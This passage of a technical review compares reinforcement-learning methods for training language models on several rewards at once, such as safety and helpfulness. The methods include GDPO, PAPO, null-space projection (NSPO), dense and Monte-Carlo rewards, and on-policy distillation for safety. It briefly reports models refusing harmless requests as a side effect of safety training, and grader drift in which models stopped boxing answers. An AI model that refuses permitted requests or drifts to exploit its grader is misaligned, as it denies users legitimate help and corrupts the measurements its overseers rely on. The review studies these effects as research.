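| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Answers over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO removed nearly all of the accuracy loss caused by the second reward in the smaller model and about a quarter of it in the larger one.

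GDPO's advantage over GRPO may not be general. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports a GDPO baseline on Qwen3-8B with average mathematics accuracy of 50.9%, against 51.0% for GRPO. GDPO also produced fewer answers within the length limit. Yuan, Diao and colleagues sampled 4 rollouts per prompt, while Liu and colleagues sampled 16. The smaller groups could explain the difference, since larger groups contain more combinations of rewards that a plain sum fails to distinguish.

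Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combined separate normalisation with adaptive multipliers. If the algorithm multiplies and adds first, each multiplier λ effectively becomes

$$\tilde\lambda_k = \lambda_k \, \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{sum}}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation within the group. Raising one multiplier changes the denominator, and with it the effective weight of every other term. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan driving routes, with a target of 99% for each of three constraints. The model stayed in the drivable area in 78.9% of ordinary scenes before training, 88.7% with adaptive multipliers on summed rewards, and 92.8% with separate normalisation. Its score for progress along the route, however, was 0.87 with summed rewards and 0.80 with separate normalisation. Neither version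 came close to 99% on this constraint.

### Gating one reward on another

Giving one objective more weight can fail to prioritize it when the other objective is easier to learn. In the mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues halved the weight on length, and the number of answers over the limit hardly changed. Safety training may have a similar problem, since refusing is much easier to learn than giving a useful answer that is also safe.

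With gating, a rollout receives one reward only if it passes a threshold on another. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, the AIME accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, which is a reasonable trade-off if correctness matters more. With GRPO, the same gate added 3.1 points of accuracy, and overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.

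Girgis and colleagues had much worse results with a gate. They used the driving benchmark's own score as the reward, and that score is zero for any scene with a collision or another serious violation. Training with this reward lowered the average score from 0.651 to 0.612, while their method with soft constraints reached 0.774. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues withheld only the secondary reward and still rewarded correctness, whereas a single violation in the driving experiment reduced the entire reward to zero.

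Even a careful gate discards some information. If a developer rewards helpfulness only when the response is safe, a well-reasoned unsafe answer and an incoherent unsafe answer get the same helpfulness reward. If every response to a prompt is unsafe and the safety grader is pass-or-fail, only helpfulness could distinguish the responses in the group, and the gate removes that signal.

### Giving one objective priority

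Yuan and colleagues use the term "advantage priority inversion" for a failure of plain sums in which a strong secondary signal outweighs an opposing primary one. Suppose safety is primary, and an unsafe but very helpful response has a safety advantage of −0.5 and a helpfulness advantage of +1.5. With a weight of 0.5 on helpfulness, the sum is −0.5 + 0.75 = +0.25, so training makes the unsafe response more likely. A smaller weight makes such reversals rarer but can't rule them out, because the sizes of the two advantages vary between rollouts.

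Their method, Primary Advantage Policy Optimization (PAPO), treats agreement and conflict differently:

$$A = \begin{cases} A_p + \alpha A_a & \text{if } A_p A_a \ge 0 \\[4pt] A_p \left[ 1 - \tanh\!\left( \dfrac{\alpha |A_a|}{|A_p| + \epsilon} \right) \right] & \text{if } A_p A_a < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here *A*ₚ is the primary advantage, *A*ₐ the auxiliary one, α the auxiliary weight and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When the two advantages agree, PAPO adds them as usual. When they conflict, the tanh term is below 1, so the auxiliary advantage can shrink the primary one towards zero but never change its sign. In the example, tanh(0.75/0.5) is about 0.905 and the result is −0.5 × 0.095, or about −0.05, so training now slightly discourages the unsafe response.

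The guarantee weakens in the next step, when the algorithm subtracts the group average. Yuan and colleagues prove that every rollout the primary objective favours still ranks above every rollout it disfavours, but they acknowledge that an individual sign can change. An invented example has four responses to a harmful request, pass-or-fail graders and α set to 1.

| Response | Safety advantage | Helpfulness advantage | Final advantage, plain sum | Final advantage, PAPO |
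|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.00 | +1.51 |
| Harmful, helpful | −0.58 | +1.73 | +1.00 | +0.29 |
| Harmful, unhelpful (two responses) | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −0.90 |

A plain sum reinforces the refusal and the helpful but harmful response equally. PAPO strongly favours the refusal, but the harmful response still gets a positive advantage because the two unhelpful responses lower the average. PAPO's priority therefore ranks the refusal higher but doesn't guarantee that training never reinforces harmful responses.

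In mathematics, with correctness as the primary objective and length as the auxiliary one, PAPO raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy to 59.9%, from 51.0% with GRPO. More of its answers also met the length limit (87.6%, compared with 81.2% for GRPO). Several of the test sets are small (AIME has 30 problems a year), but the accuracy gain held up when Yuan and colleagues sampled several answers per problem. Fewer of PAPO's sampled answers met the length limit, however (89.9%, compared with 96.9% for GRPO), which is roughly what should happen when the objectives compete and the rule puts correctness first.

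The safety experiments used two models that read both images and text, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Yuan and colleagues started from an existing multimodal version of Safe RLHF, with about 30,000 pairs of responses labelled separately for safety and helpfulness. They kept its training setup but replaced the Lagrangian combination with PAPO, applied token by token in PPO, with safety as the primary reward and helpfulness as the auxiliary one. They tested the models on held-out prompts from the same dataset and on MM-SafetyBench, which has 5,040 text-image pairs across 13 risky scenarios. PAPO improved safety on both models while keeping helpfulness high. On Qwen2-VL-7B, it had the best safety scores of the methods compared and the best or nearly the best helpfulness. This is some evidence that the rule works for safety, although the detailed analysis of why PAPO works comes only from mathematics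 and tool use.

Making safety the auxiliary objective would instead protect helpfulness from the safety signal. A helpful response with a primary advantage of +0.5 and a safety advantage of −1.5 would get −0.25 from a plain sum but about +0.05 from PAPO, before the group average is subtracted. No matter how harmful the response was, the safety signal could at most reduce its reinforcement to nearly zero. Safety alone would decide the outcome only when every rollout was equally helpful. That may be acceptable for a mild preference, such as avoiding rude language, but it would be worse than a plain sum for preventing help with weapons.

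Putting safety first carries a different risk on harmless prompts. If a pass-or-fail grader marks every response safe, the safety advantage is zero and training correctly favours the more helpful ones. Continuous scores rarely tie exactly, so normalisation could turn a meaningless gap between 0.97 and 0.98 into a full-sized advantage, which PAPO would then prioritise over helpfulness. A developer could avoid this by treating all scores above a threshold as equal.

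### Projecting the safety gradient

All of these methods merge scores. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) introduces NSPO, which instead restricts how a safety reward can change the model's weights. NSPO trains only on safety prompts and is meant to leave the model's behaviour on general tasks unchanged.

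Each linear layer in a language model multiplies its input activations by a weight matrix *W*. Let *K* be a matrix whose columns are the activations that enter the layer when the model processes general text. If safety training changes the weights by Δ and Δ*K* = 0, then

$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = WK$$

and the layer produces the same output on that text as before. The updates with this property make up the null space of *K*. In Young's geometric account of the safety tax, NSPO allows only safety updates at right angles to capability.

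To find the null space, Niu and colleagues run 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the starting model and record each layer's inputs. *K* has one column per token, so they work with the much smaller square matrix *KK*ᵀ, which has the same null space. They decompose it into eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the recorded inputs lies along that direction. They keep the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix *Û* and multiply every safety gradient by *ÛÛ*ᵀ, which removes the part of the gradient that would disturb general tasks. They also drop GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model, arguing that it pulls the model back towards its less safe starting point.

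Niu and colleagues prove that the projection never lengthens a gradient, and that a small enough step along the projected gradient does not make the safety objective worse. The step could still fail to improve the objective if the whole safety gradient lay in directions that general tasks use. They also prove that general capability is unaffected, but this proof covers only the recorded activations and requires directions that the general examples don't use at all. Real eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so Niu and colleagues keep every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.0005, which means the condition Δ*K* = 0 holds only approximately.

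The experimental results are strong nonetheless. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and on two mathematics benchmarks. W-DOOR and BFPO are earlier safety training methods.

| Training method | Harmful responses on HarmBench | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.8% | 81.7% | 74.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 32.3% | 75.3% | 44.6% |
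| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 57.9% | 37.2% |
| BFPO | 11.3% | 83.9% | 74.6% |
| NSPO | 0.5% | 82.0% | 75.1% |

NSPO matched W-DOOR's safety on this test without W-DOOR's loss of 24 to 38 points in mathematics. BFPO kept the mathematics scores but improved safety much less, and it needed general data in the training mix. Safe RLHF made this model less safe, in contrast to its results on Alpaca-7B, so a method's results on an unsafe starting model may be a poor guide to its results on one that developers have already trained for safety. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, NSPO cut harmful responses on HarmBench from 7.5% to 0.2%, with a loss of about 3 points on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. None of the 14 benchmarks measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. Such refusals are a common side effect of safety training, and tests of mathematics and code could easily miss them.

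NSPO's projection takes little compute. On the Llama model, a training step took 84.8 seconds with NSPO, 81.2 with GRPO without the drift penalty, and 108.5 with standard GRPO. On Qwen, the times were 102.3, 94.3 and 128.9 seconds. The projection therefore added 5–8%, but NSPO was still over 20% faster than standard GRPO because it had no drift penalty to compute. Its peak memory was 2–5% higher than standard GRPO's.

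Niu and colleagues also trained NSPO on only 11,000 safety examples, 40% of the dataset, while the competing methods used all of it. Adding the rest made virtually no difference to NSPO. The other methods might also have done equally well on 40%, so this result doesn't show that the projection made the remaining examples redundant.

With NSPO, the trade-off between safety and capability depends on the choice of projection. Raising the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000 preserved more capability but made the model less safe, because more examples leave fewer unused directions. A higher eigenvalue threshold had the opposite effect. NSPO assumes that capability training has finished. If a developer kept training for mathematics in the same run, the model would start using new directions, and the developer would probably have to keep recomputing the projection.

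### What shared rollouts save

If two rewards apply to the same prompts, a developer can compute both from one set of rollouts. For example, a developer who trains a coding agent with 16 rollouts per task can add a reward for secure code without generating any more text, while a separate security run on the same tasks would need another 16 rollouts per task. This matches the theoretical result that one set of samples can serve many constraints. Merging methods such as GDPO and PAPO need no extra rollouts because they only do arithmetic on the scores.

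The saving from shared rollouts depends on how much the safety prompts overlap with the other prompts. Rollouts from algebra problems provide almost no signal about whether a model will help build a weapon, because none of them is harmful and the safety advantage is therefore zero or noise. The developer still has to pay for separate safety prompts and their rollouts. Shared rollouts are most useful for agents, which can fail at a task or act unsafely while doing it.

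Each added reward also needs its own grading. Some graders, such as a length check, take almost no compute. Ye and colleagues grade image captions with several language model calls. One call splits each caption into separate claims, and others verify the claims against the image, compare them with a reference caption and score the writing. Niu and colleagues graded the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's training rollouts with Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter safety classifier. At the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, the classifier needs 1.5 times as many operations to read a response as the model needed to write it. But the classifier finishes much sooner because it can process all the tokens at once.

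Adaptive multipliers, PAPO and NSPO reduce tuning but don't eliminate it. With adaptive multipliers, developers choose limits instead of searching over weights, and limits are easier to interpret. PAPO still has a weight, which Yuan and colleagues set to 1 in mathematics but 0.3 for tool use with PPO. NSPO requires a threshold and a sample of general tasks.

The rewards can also interfere with one another, no matter how well the algorithm merges them. Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors to a GDPO run that already rewarded passing tests and short answers. Errors on the Taco programming benchmark fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the share of tests passed also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%.

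## Testing whether a denser reward repays its compute

Most of the merging methods in the previous section use one score per objective for each rollout. A dense reward might help the model reach the same level of safety in fewer rollouts, but some kinds of dense reward use far more compute than they save.

### What the extra detail costs

The most direct way to get a dense reward is to have people mark each step of a solution as right or wrong. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that this takes staff time and is hard to scale. They avoid step labels by training a grader on outcomes alone. Their 4-billion-parameter model reads a solution, reasons about it in text, labels every step, and predicts whether the final answer is right. Only that last prediction earns a reward, but checking the steps helps the model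 get it right, so the step labels improve too. Training took only 3,200 solutions with right-or-wrong labels. A developer would still need compute to run such a grader on every rollout, since it generates text each time.

A critic, such as the extra network in PPO, predicts how much reward a partly finished rollout will eventually receive. The change in that prediction across a step is the step's credit. A critic needs no extra rollouts, but it takes memory and training time.

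A Monte-Carlo reward uses sampling in place of both the labels and the second network. The model writes several continuations of a partial solution, and the share that reach the right answer estimates how promising the partial solution was. Every point scored needs its own continuations, so scoring can use many more tokens than the rollouts themselves. Fan and colleagues add that the estimate can diverge from whether a step is correct. A model can make a mistake in one step and still recover to reach the right answer.

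The reward signals that need the least compute reuse rollouts the run has already produced. Comparing what different rollouts did in the same situation takes only arithmetic. Scoring each token with a teacher model's probabilities, as on-policy distillation does, takes one pass of the teacher over existing text.

Whether any of these signals saves compute depends on a simple relation:

$$\text{total gain} \approx \text{gain per update} \times \frac{\text{compute budget}}{\text{compute per update}}$$

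If a dense reward makes each update take ten times as much compute, each update has to be more than ten times as useful to justify it. A reward that adds only 1% to the compute just has to help slightly. These thresholds are approximate because later updates usually help less than early ones.

### 1,668 runs at matched compute

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a denser reward justifies the compute it uses. They trained six small models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, four from the Qwen family and two from Llama, on MATH problems with numeric answers. The 1,668 runs took 1,468 GPU-hours. Every method got the same budget, measured in both GPU-hours and generated tokens, including tokens it later discarded.

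Singh and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study. They kept these plans in the project's files, not in a public registry, so the dates are harder for outsiders to check. By their own audit, 27 of 34 plans were final before the main runs began, and six of the other seven changed only in comments.

Standard GRPO sampled 8 rollouts for each of 8 prompts and rewarded only the final answer. The Monte-Carlo version also cut each rollout at five fixed points and sampled four continuations from each cut. It then added the change in success rate across each segment to that segment's advantage. One update needed 64 rollouts and up to 1,280 continuations, and the continuations made up 91% of generated tokens.

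On Qwen2.5-1.5B, training with the Monte-Carlo reward scored 1.5 percentage points higher than standard GRPO after the same number of updates. With the same 12.25 million tokens, however, it completed 50 updates while standard GRPO completed 584, and it scored 14.3 points lower.

Token counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the model generates the continuations but doesn't train on them. The same number of tokens took 0.14 hours on one GPU with the Monte-Carlo reward and 0.43 hours with standard GRPO. When Singh and colleagues compared the two at equal training time, standard GRPO still led by 7.8 points and was ahead in all twelve seeds (repeats of the run with different random numbers).

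The table gives the accuracy of each of five dense signals minus that of standard GRPO on the same model, in percentage points. The first row comes from a repeat on twelve new seeds, so it differs slightly from the 14.3 above.

| Dense signal | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Monte-Carlo, 4 continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Monte-Carlo, 2 continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
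| Monte-Carlo, 1 continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, credit from changes in its prediction | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, prediction subtracted as a baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

Using fewer continuations helped because random variation between them accounted for only about 4% of the squared size of the update, so the second, third and fourth mostly added precision that training did not need. The critics were simple regressions on the model's internal activations and generated no tokens, but fitting them still added 23–24% to training time, enough to turn the small lead in the last row into a deficit.

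The Monte-Carlo reward also lost at equal tokens on three Qwen3 models, by 8 to 10 points, though with only three seeds each. The main setting may have put it at an unusual disadvantage. Responses were limited to 380 tokens, and 73% of the model's initial responses reached that limit, so every run spent part of its training learning to finish within it. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit fell to 6.6 points.

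Singh and colleagues also gave four variants as much training time as standard GRPO needed to use up its token budget, with the longer limit and eight seeds. The variant with four continuations generated 3.2 times the token budget but still trailed standard GRPO by 3.3 points. The variant with one continuation trailed by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. Another variant trained on the continuations instead of discarding them. Its larger updates took 78% of its time, and it trailed by 5.2 points.

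The last variant, which also trailed by 1.1 points, adapted an earlier dense method called VinePPO. The original VinePPO outperformed GRPO using nine continuations at every reasoning step and models already fine-tuned on the task. Singh and colleagues tested neither condition, so their result does not refute VinePPO.

### Why a good gradient can still train badly

A developer might try to vet a dense reward without a full training run by checking on one batch whether its update points in a direction that raises accuracy. Singh and colleagues estimated that direction from separate samples and compared it with the part of the dense update that standard GRPO could not have produced by reweighting whole rollouts. The average cosine was 0.84, where 1 means the same direction. When they shuffled the credit within each rollout, the cosine dropped to about zero, so the Monte-Carlo reward carried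 information about which steps helped.

In a separate study with a higher learning rate, training with a small weight on the Monte-Carlo reward gave results within 3 points of standard GRPO after the same number of updates, while a large weight lowered them by 12.4 points. In a run with the large weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% while the cosine stayed at or above 0.969. The likely cause is over-optimisation, since the model drifted about 30 times as far from its starting point as it did with a small weight.

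A second test estimates how much progress an update makes per token. It ranked the three Monte-Carlo rewards in the right order, but when Singh and colleagues used it to predict accuracy, its predictions were too high for all five signals in the table, by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average. These errors are as large as the gains a developer would be looking for. The test describes one step from the initial model, but training takes many steps, each of which changes the model.

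### Choosing prompts instead

Targeting did produce a gain under the same matched budgets. For each update, Singh and colleagues drew 24 candidate prompts and used a small regression to predict the model's success rate on each. They trained on the six with predictions closest to 50%, plus two others chosen at random. Scoring the candidates generates no tokens, but it made runs 9–14% longer.

With the same number of tokens, this filter raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B (54 seeds) and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B (60 seeds). With the same training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. The filter also raised accuracy on 1,543 test problems that no earlier study had used. Picking prompts at random from the same 24 candidates gave no such gain, so the improvement came from how the filter chose prompts. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same pool of problems.

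Singh and colleagues found that the filter tended to help when the model was likely to fail on more than half of the candidate prompts. In that case, moving towards a 50% failure rate means training on easier prompts. This rule predicted gains better than the increase in mixed groups, meaning those whose rewards are not all identical and so give GRPO a signal. The filter raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 points in every setting with the usual learning rate, but accuracy rose in only some of them. Five of six preregistered tests agreed with the failure-rate rule, although four of the five were predictions of no gain. Generating rollouts and then discarding the uniform groups also produces mixed groups, but it lost 1.8 points because the discarded tokens counted towards the budget.

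The filter mostly sped up training. It reached standard GRPO's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens, and on Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the training budget shrank its lead from 1.9 points to 0.5. Developers could have gotten most of the same benefit by raising the learning rate instead. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the rate brought standard GRPO level with the filter. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a constant doubled rate lowered accuracy, but a rate that started at double and decayed to zero came within half a point of the filter.

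### Cheap dense signals that did help

Singh and colleagues mostly tested one expensive kind of dense reward. The evidence is better for signals that need few or no extra rollouts.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* uses the model as its own teacher. After attempting a problem, the model rescores every token of the attempt with an error message or a successful rollout added to its context. Tokens that become less likely with this added context get a negative advantage. Rescoring takes one extra pass over the text and no new rollouts. The comparison with GRPO is fair because both methods use tuned settings and run for equal wall-clock time on the same hardware.

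Self-distillation averaged 70.2% accuracy across science and tool-use tasks with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, while GRPO averaged 66.6%. GRPO was ahead after five hours in three of the ten combinations of model and task. On programming problems, self-distillation scored 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%, and self-distillation matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the generations. Averaging the token scores into a single score per rollout still beat GRPO, so part of the gain came from the feedback itself.

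Self-distillation's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B self-distillation did worse. Singh and colleagues ran most of their dense-reward tests on that model, so their results may be weak evidence about signals that depend on a model's ability to recognise its own mistakes. *H-OPD* (2026), which used separate teacher models, also found that faster learning made up for the teachers' extra passes at matched compute.

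Monte-Carlo rewards can also be computed with less compute. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (Teng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits rollouts at only one point. The method generates a group of openings, keeps one, and continues all the rollouts from it. It scores the opening by the average outcome and the continuations by the differences between outcomes, so it needs about as many samples as GRPO. It beat the strongest competing method by a relative 3.9% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.2% on a 3-billion-parameter one.

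Teng and colleagues blame the failure of ordinary Monte-Carlo rewards on noise. Early in a solution, the success rate is close to the model's average for that prompt, whatever the first tokens are, so with eight continuations per point the estimated advantages often had the wrong sign. Singh and colleagues' measurements suggest that the problem was compute instead, since noise made up little of their update and using fewer continuations worked better. One group assigned credit token by token and the other over long segments, so both explanations could be right.

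### Long tasks and larger models

Credit assignment, or working out which steps led to a result, gets harder as tasks get longer. An agent that browses websites or edits code may take dozens of turns before it receives any reward. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes outcome-only rewards as growing sparser and noisier per step as the task lengthens. A dense signal could therefore help more on these long tasks than on a short mathematics problem.

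Some of the largest gains come from comparing existing rollouts. The GiGPO algorithm finds states that several rollouts visited and compares the results of the actions they took there. In *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on simulated household tasks with groups of eight rollouts. Averaged over three seeds, the model succeeded 72.8% of the time when trained with GRPO, 87.5% with GiGPO, and 92.7% with their refinement of GiGPO. The refinement added 0.1% to the time GiGPO spends computing advantages.

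The refinement corrects for luck. Suppose seven rollouts take action A from some state and six succeed, while one takes action B and succeeds. GiGPO gives B more credit than A based on a single trial. The refinement measures how much of the variation in outcomes the choice of action explains, here only about 2%, and its basic formula scales down the step-level credit to match. The approach relies on rollouts returning to the same states, which is common in a simulated house but may be rare elsewhere.

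GiGPO has done much worse on web research. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Credit* that it scored 13.3% on the GAIA benchmark with a small Gemma model, against 34.3% for GRPO. In their own method, the model summarises its progress during a long search and cites the turns that mattered. A turn gets extra credit if only successful rollouts cite it, and extra blame if only failed ones do. With Qwen3-32B, this method reached 47.0% accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, against 33.3% for GRPO.

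That comparison favors the method, because its agent took 39 turns per question and GRPO's took 13. In a fairer baseline, the agent writes similar summaries but training spreads the credit evenly. That agent took 41 turns per question and scored 36.9%, which suggests that better credit assignment added about 10 points. The test has only 83 questions, so 10 points is about eight questions.

Extra sampling can also be worth the compute on long tasks. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix software bugs. At a few decision points in a rollout, their method restores the saved state of the environment, tries a different action and continues to the end of the task. The difference between the original result and the new one becomes the advantage of the original action. On SWE-bench Verified, their method solved 41.7% of tasks, compared with 36.7%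 for GRPO with the same wall-clock time on the same hardware. This is the clearest evidence against extending the Monte-Carlo result from short mathematics problems to agents. The method probably benefits from branching at only a few points, whereas Singh and colleagues cut every rollout five times.

Critics look better on long tasks as well. *Odysseus* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to play *Super Mario Land*, which can take over 100 turns. PPO with a small critic improved far more than GRPO, and adding process rewards (dense rewards for individual steps) to GRPO did not help. The comparison was per training sample, not per GPU-hour. *T1* (2026) gives two practical reasons to prefer a critic for long jobs in a computer terminal: GRPO has to repeat each task several times to form a group, and it can't score the group until the slowest rollout finishes.

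Training a critic may be less worthwhile for developers with a lot of compute. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), critics were worth the compute needed to train them at small budgets, but at large budgets GRPO matched PPO with less compute. The batch size GRPO needed to match PPO grew with the length of the task.

There is still little evidence on larger models. Singh and colleagues did 43 dense-reward runs on Qwen2.5-7B, and no configuration beat standard GRPO's average gain, even with an equal number of updates. Yin and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with three seeds. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tests models of up to 30 billion parameters, with one run per method.

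### How to judge an efficiency claim

None of these studies measured safety. Singh and colleagues tested mathematics, and the rest covered science, code, web search, games and household tasks. The same compute calculation should apply to a safety reward, but the gain per update may differ. A safety reward could also need more compute, because in the Monte-Carlo setup above, a grader that is itself a language model would have to process up to 1,280 continuations for every 64 rollouts.

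A test of whether a method reduces the compute needed for safety training should count every token and GPU-hour, including those used for discarded rollouts, continuations and the grader. Both measures matter, since one critic was 0.7 points ahead at equal tokens but 0.7 points behind at equal time. Agents also use resources outside the GPU, such as tool calls and the isolated environments they run in. *Muted Distillation* (2026) sets a good example by stating that its GRPO runs used eight times as much rollout compute per step, so the comparison was not matched. The count should also include what the model uses after training. In *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a dense reward raised average accuracy from GRPO's 38.9% to 42.4%, but the trained model made twice as many tool calls per question.

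The next step is to rerun the baseline and retune at least its learning rate. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its GRPO results from another paper and compares them with selected checkpoints of its own method. A gap measured that way could come from the training setup or the choice of checkpoint. If the method has a side effect, such as moving through the training data faster, the test also needs a control with the same side effect but without the method. Singh and colleagues used random choice as this kind of control.

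The comparison should use several seeds, and any small gain should be repeated on new ones. On Qwen3-1.7B, Singh and colleagues saw a gain from prompt selection across six seeds, but it did not reappear in eighteen more. Three seeds may be enough to detect a 15-point difference, but not a 1-point one.

Finally, a developer can check the grader for drift. The default grader in the mathematics runs looked for a boxed answer and, if there was none, used the last number in the response. Some models gradually stopped boxing their answers, and in one study this affected 49 of 408 evaluations. A grader that accepted only boxed answers eliminated the drift without lowering accuracy. A safety grader leaves more room for this kind of drift, because "harmless" is much harder to define than a number in a box. One way to detect it is to have people or a stricter grader rescore samples from the start,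 middle and end of training, and see whether the gap between the new and original scores grows.

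## Supervising safety token by token

Token-by-token scores from a teacher model worked well in the previous section's science and programming experiments, and several 2026 papers apply them to safety training. If only a few tokens determine whether a response is safe, a signal that acts mainly on those tokens might preserve the model's other abilities and so reduce the safety tax.

### Matching a teacher's probabilities

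In on-policy distillation, the student, which is the model being trained, generates a rollout. At each position in the rollout, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token. An update then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student generates new rollouts after the update, so the teacher always scores the student's current behaviour.

The usual measure of distance between the two sets of probabilities is the KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Thinking Machines Lab uses the reverse form, which gives the loss

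$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \sum_{v} p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the student's rollout, *v* runs over all possible next tokens, and *p*ₛ and *p*ₜ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. In an invented example, a response to a harmful request can start with one of three tokens.

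| First token | Student | Teacher | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.10 | +1.36 |
| "Sorry" | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.28 |
| "Well" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The loss at this position is 1.08, and reducing it moves probability from "Sure" to "Sorry". Some methods score only the token the student wrote, and give it an advantage equal to the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. That advantage is −1.95 for "Sure" and +1.39 for "Sorry". At a later position where the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 and the teacher gives them 0.88 and 0.12, the loss is only 0.002, so that position hardly affects training. Unlike distillation, GRPO would give both positions the same advantage and can't learn from a single rollout.

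The added compute is one pass of the teacher over each rollout, similar to the pass GRPO's drift penalty needs. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that on-policy distillation matched reinforcement learning on a mathematics benchmark with roughly 10% of the compute. This saving depends on already having a good teacher.

Fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote doesn't train the student on its own mistakes, a problem that *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls exposure bias. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compared this approach with on-policy distillation for safety. The teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, which learned safe behaviour during pretraining, and the student was an ordinary model of the same size. On-policy distillation brought the student closest to the teacher's resistance to attacks and largely preserved its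 usefulness. Training on the teacher's text sometimes left the student less robust than ordinary safety training did.

### A teacher with private instructions

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra text in its context. For safety training, that text can be an instruction instead of the error messages and successful attempts used for programming tasks.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls its version OPSA. On harmful prompts, the teacher's instruction says the request is harmful and allows only a refusal. On harmless prompts, it says the request is safe and forbids refusals and disclaimers. The student sees only the prompt and learns to respond as if it had read the instruction.

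The instruction also includes labels from the training prompts that mark which requests are harmful, so the teacher doesn't have to identify them itself, as the student is learning to do. A developer needs labelled prompts, but no model answers or reward model.

Fu and colleagues measured where in a response the instruction matters by comparing Qwen3-0.6B's probabilities with and without it, across 500 of the model's responses to harmful prompts. The divergence peaked in the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was largest on openers such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", and on formatting marks that begin a structured answer. Supervised fine-tuning gives every position equal weight, so most of its loss comes from text after the point where the response has begun to comply or refuse.

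The student's safety depends on how well the teacher's instruction works. GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate instructions, and Fu and colleagues scored each by its flip rate, the share of harmful prompts on which the instruction turns an unsafe response into a safe one. Measuring this requires no training. On Qwen3-0.6B, a one-line instruction to refuse silently had a flip rate of 11%, and the strict instruction described above had 77.5%. After training on 96 harmful prompts and a varying number of harmless ones, the student taught with the one-line instruction gave harmful responses to 73% of HarmBench requests, compared with 5% for the student taught with the strict instruction. Higher flip rates were also associated with fewer harmful responses on the two other small models tested, but each comparison had only three instructions.

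Fu and colleagues report that the same two sets of students refused, on average, 0.3% and 23.5% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark called WildBenign. This contradicts their claim that the improvement came with no matching rise in over-refusal, meaning refusals of harmless requests.

### A smaller safety tax, with exceptions

The main experiments used five reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with two supervised fine-tuning methods, SafeChain and ThinkSafe, using prompts from the same set of 40,000. SafeChain trains the model on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. ThinkSafe instructs the model to refuse harmful requests, then trains it on those of its own answers that the Llama Guard classifier rates as safe. The table shows averages over the five models.

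| Measure | Before training | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 54.1% | 41.3% | 17.2% | 12.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| Reasoning and coding score | 68.3 | 63.8 | 64.8 | 67.9 |

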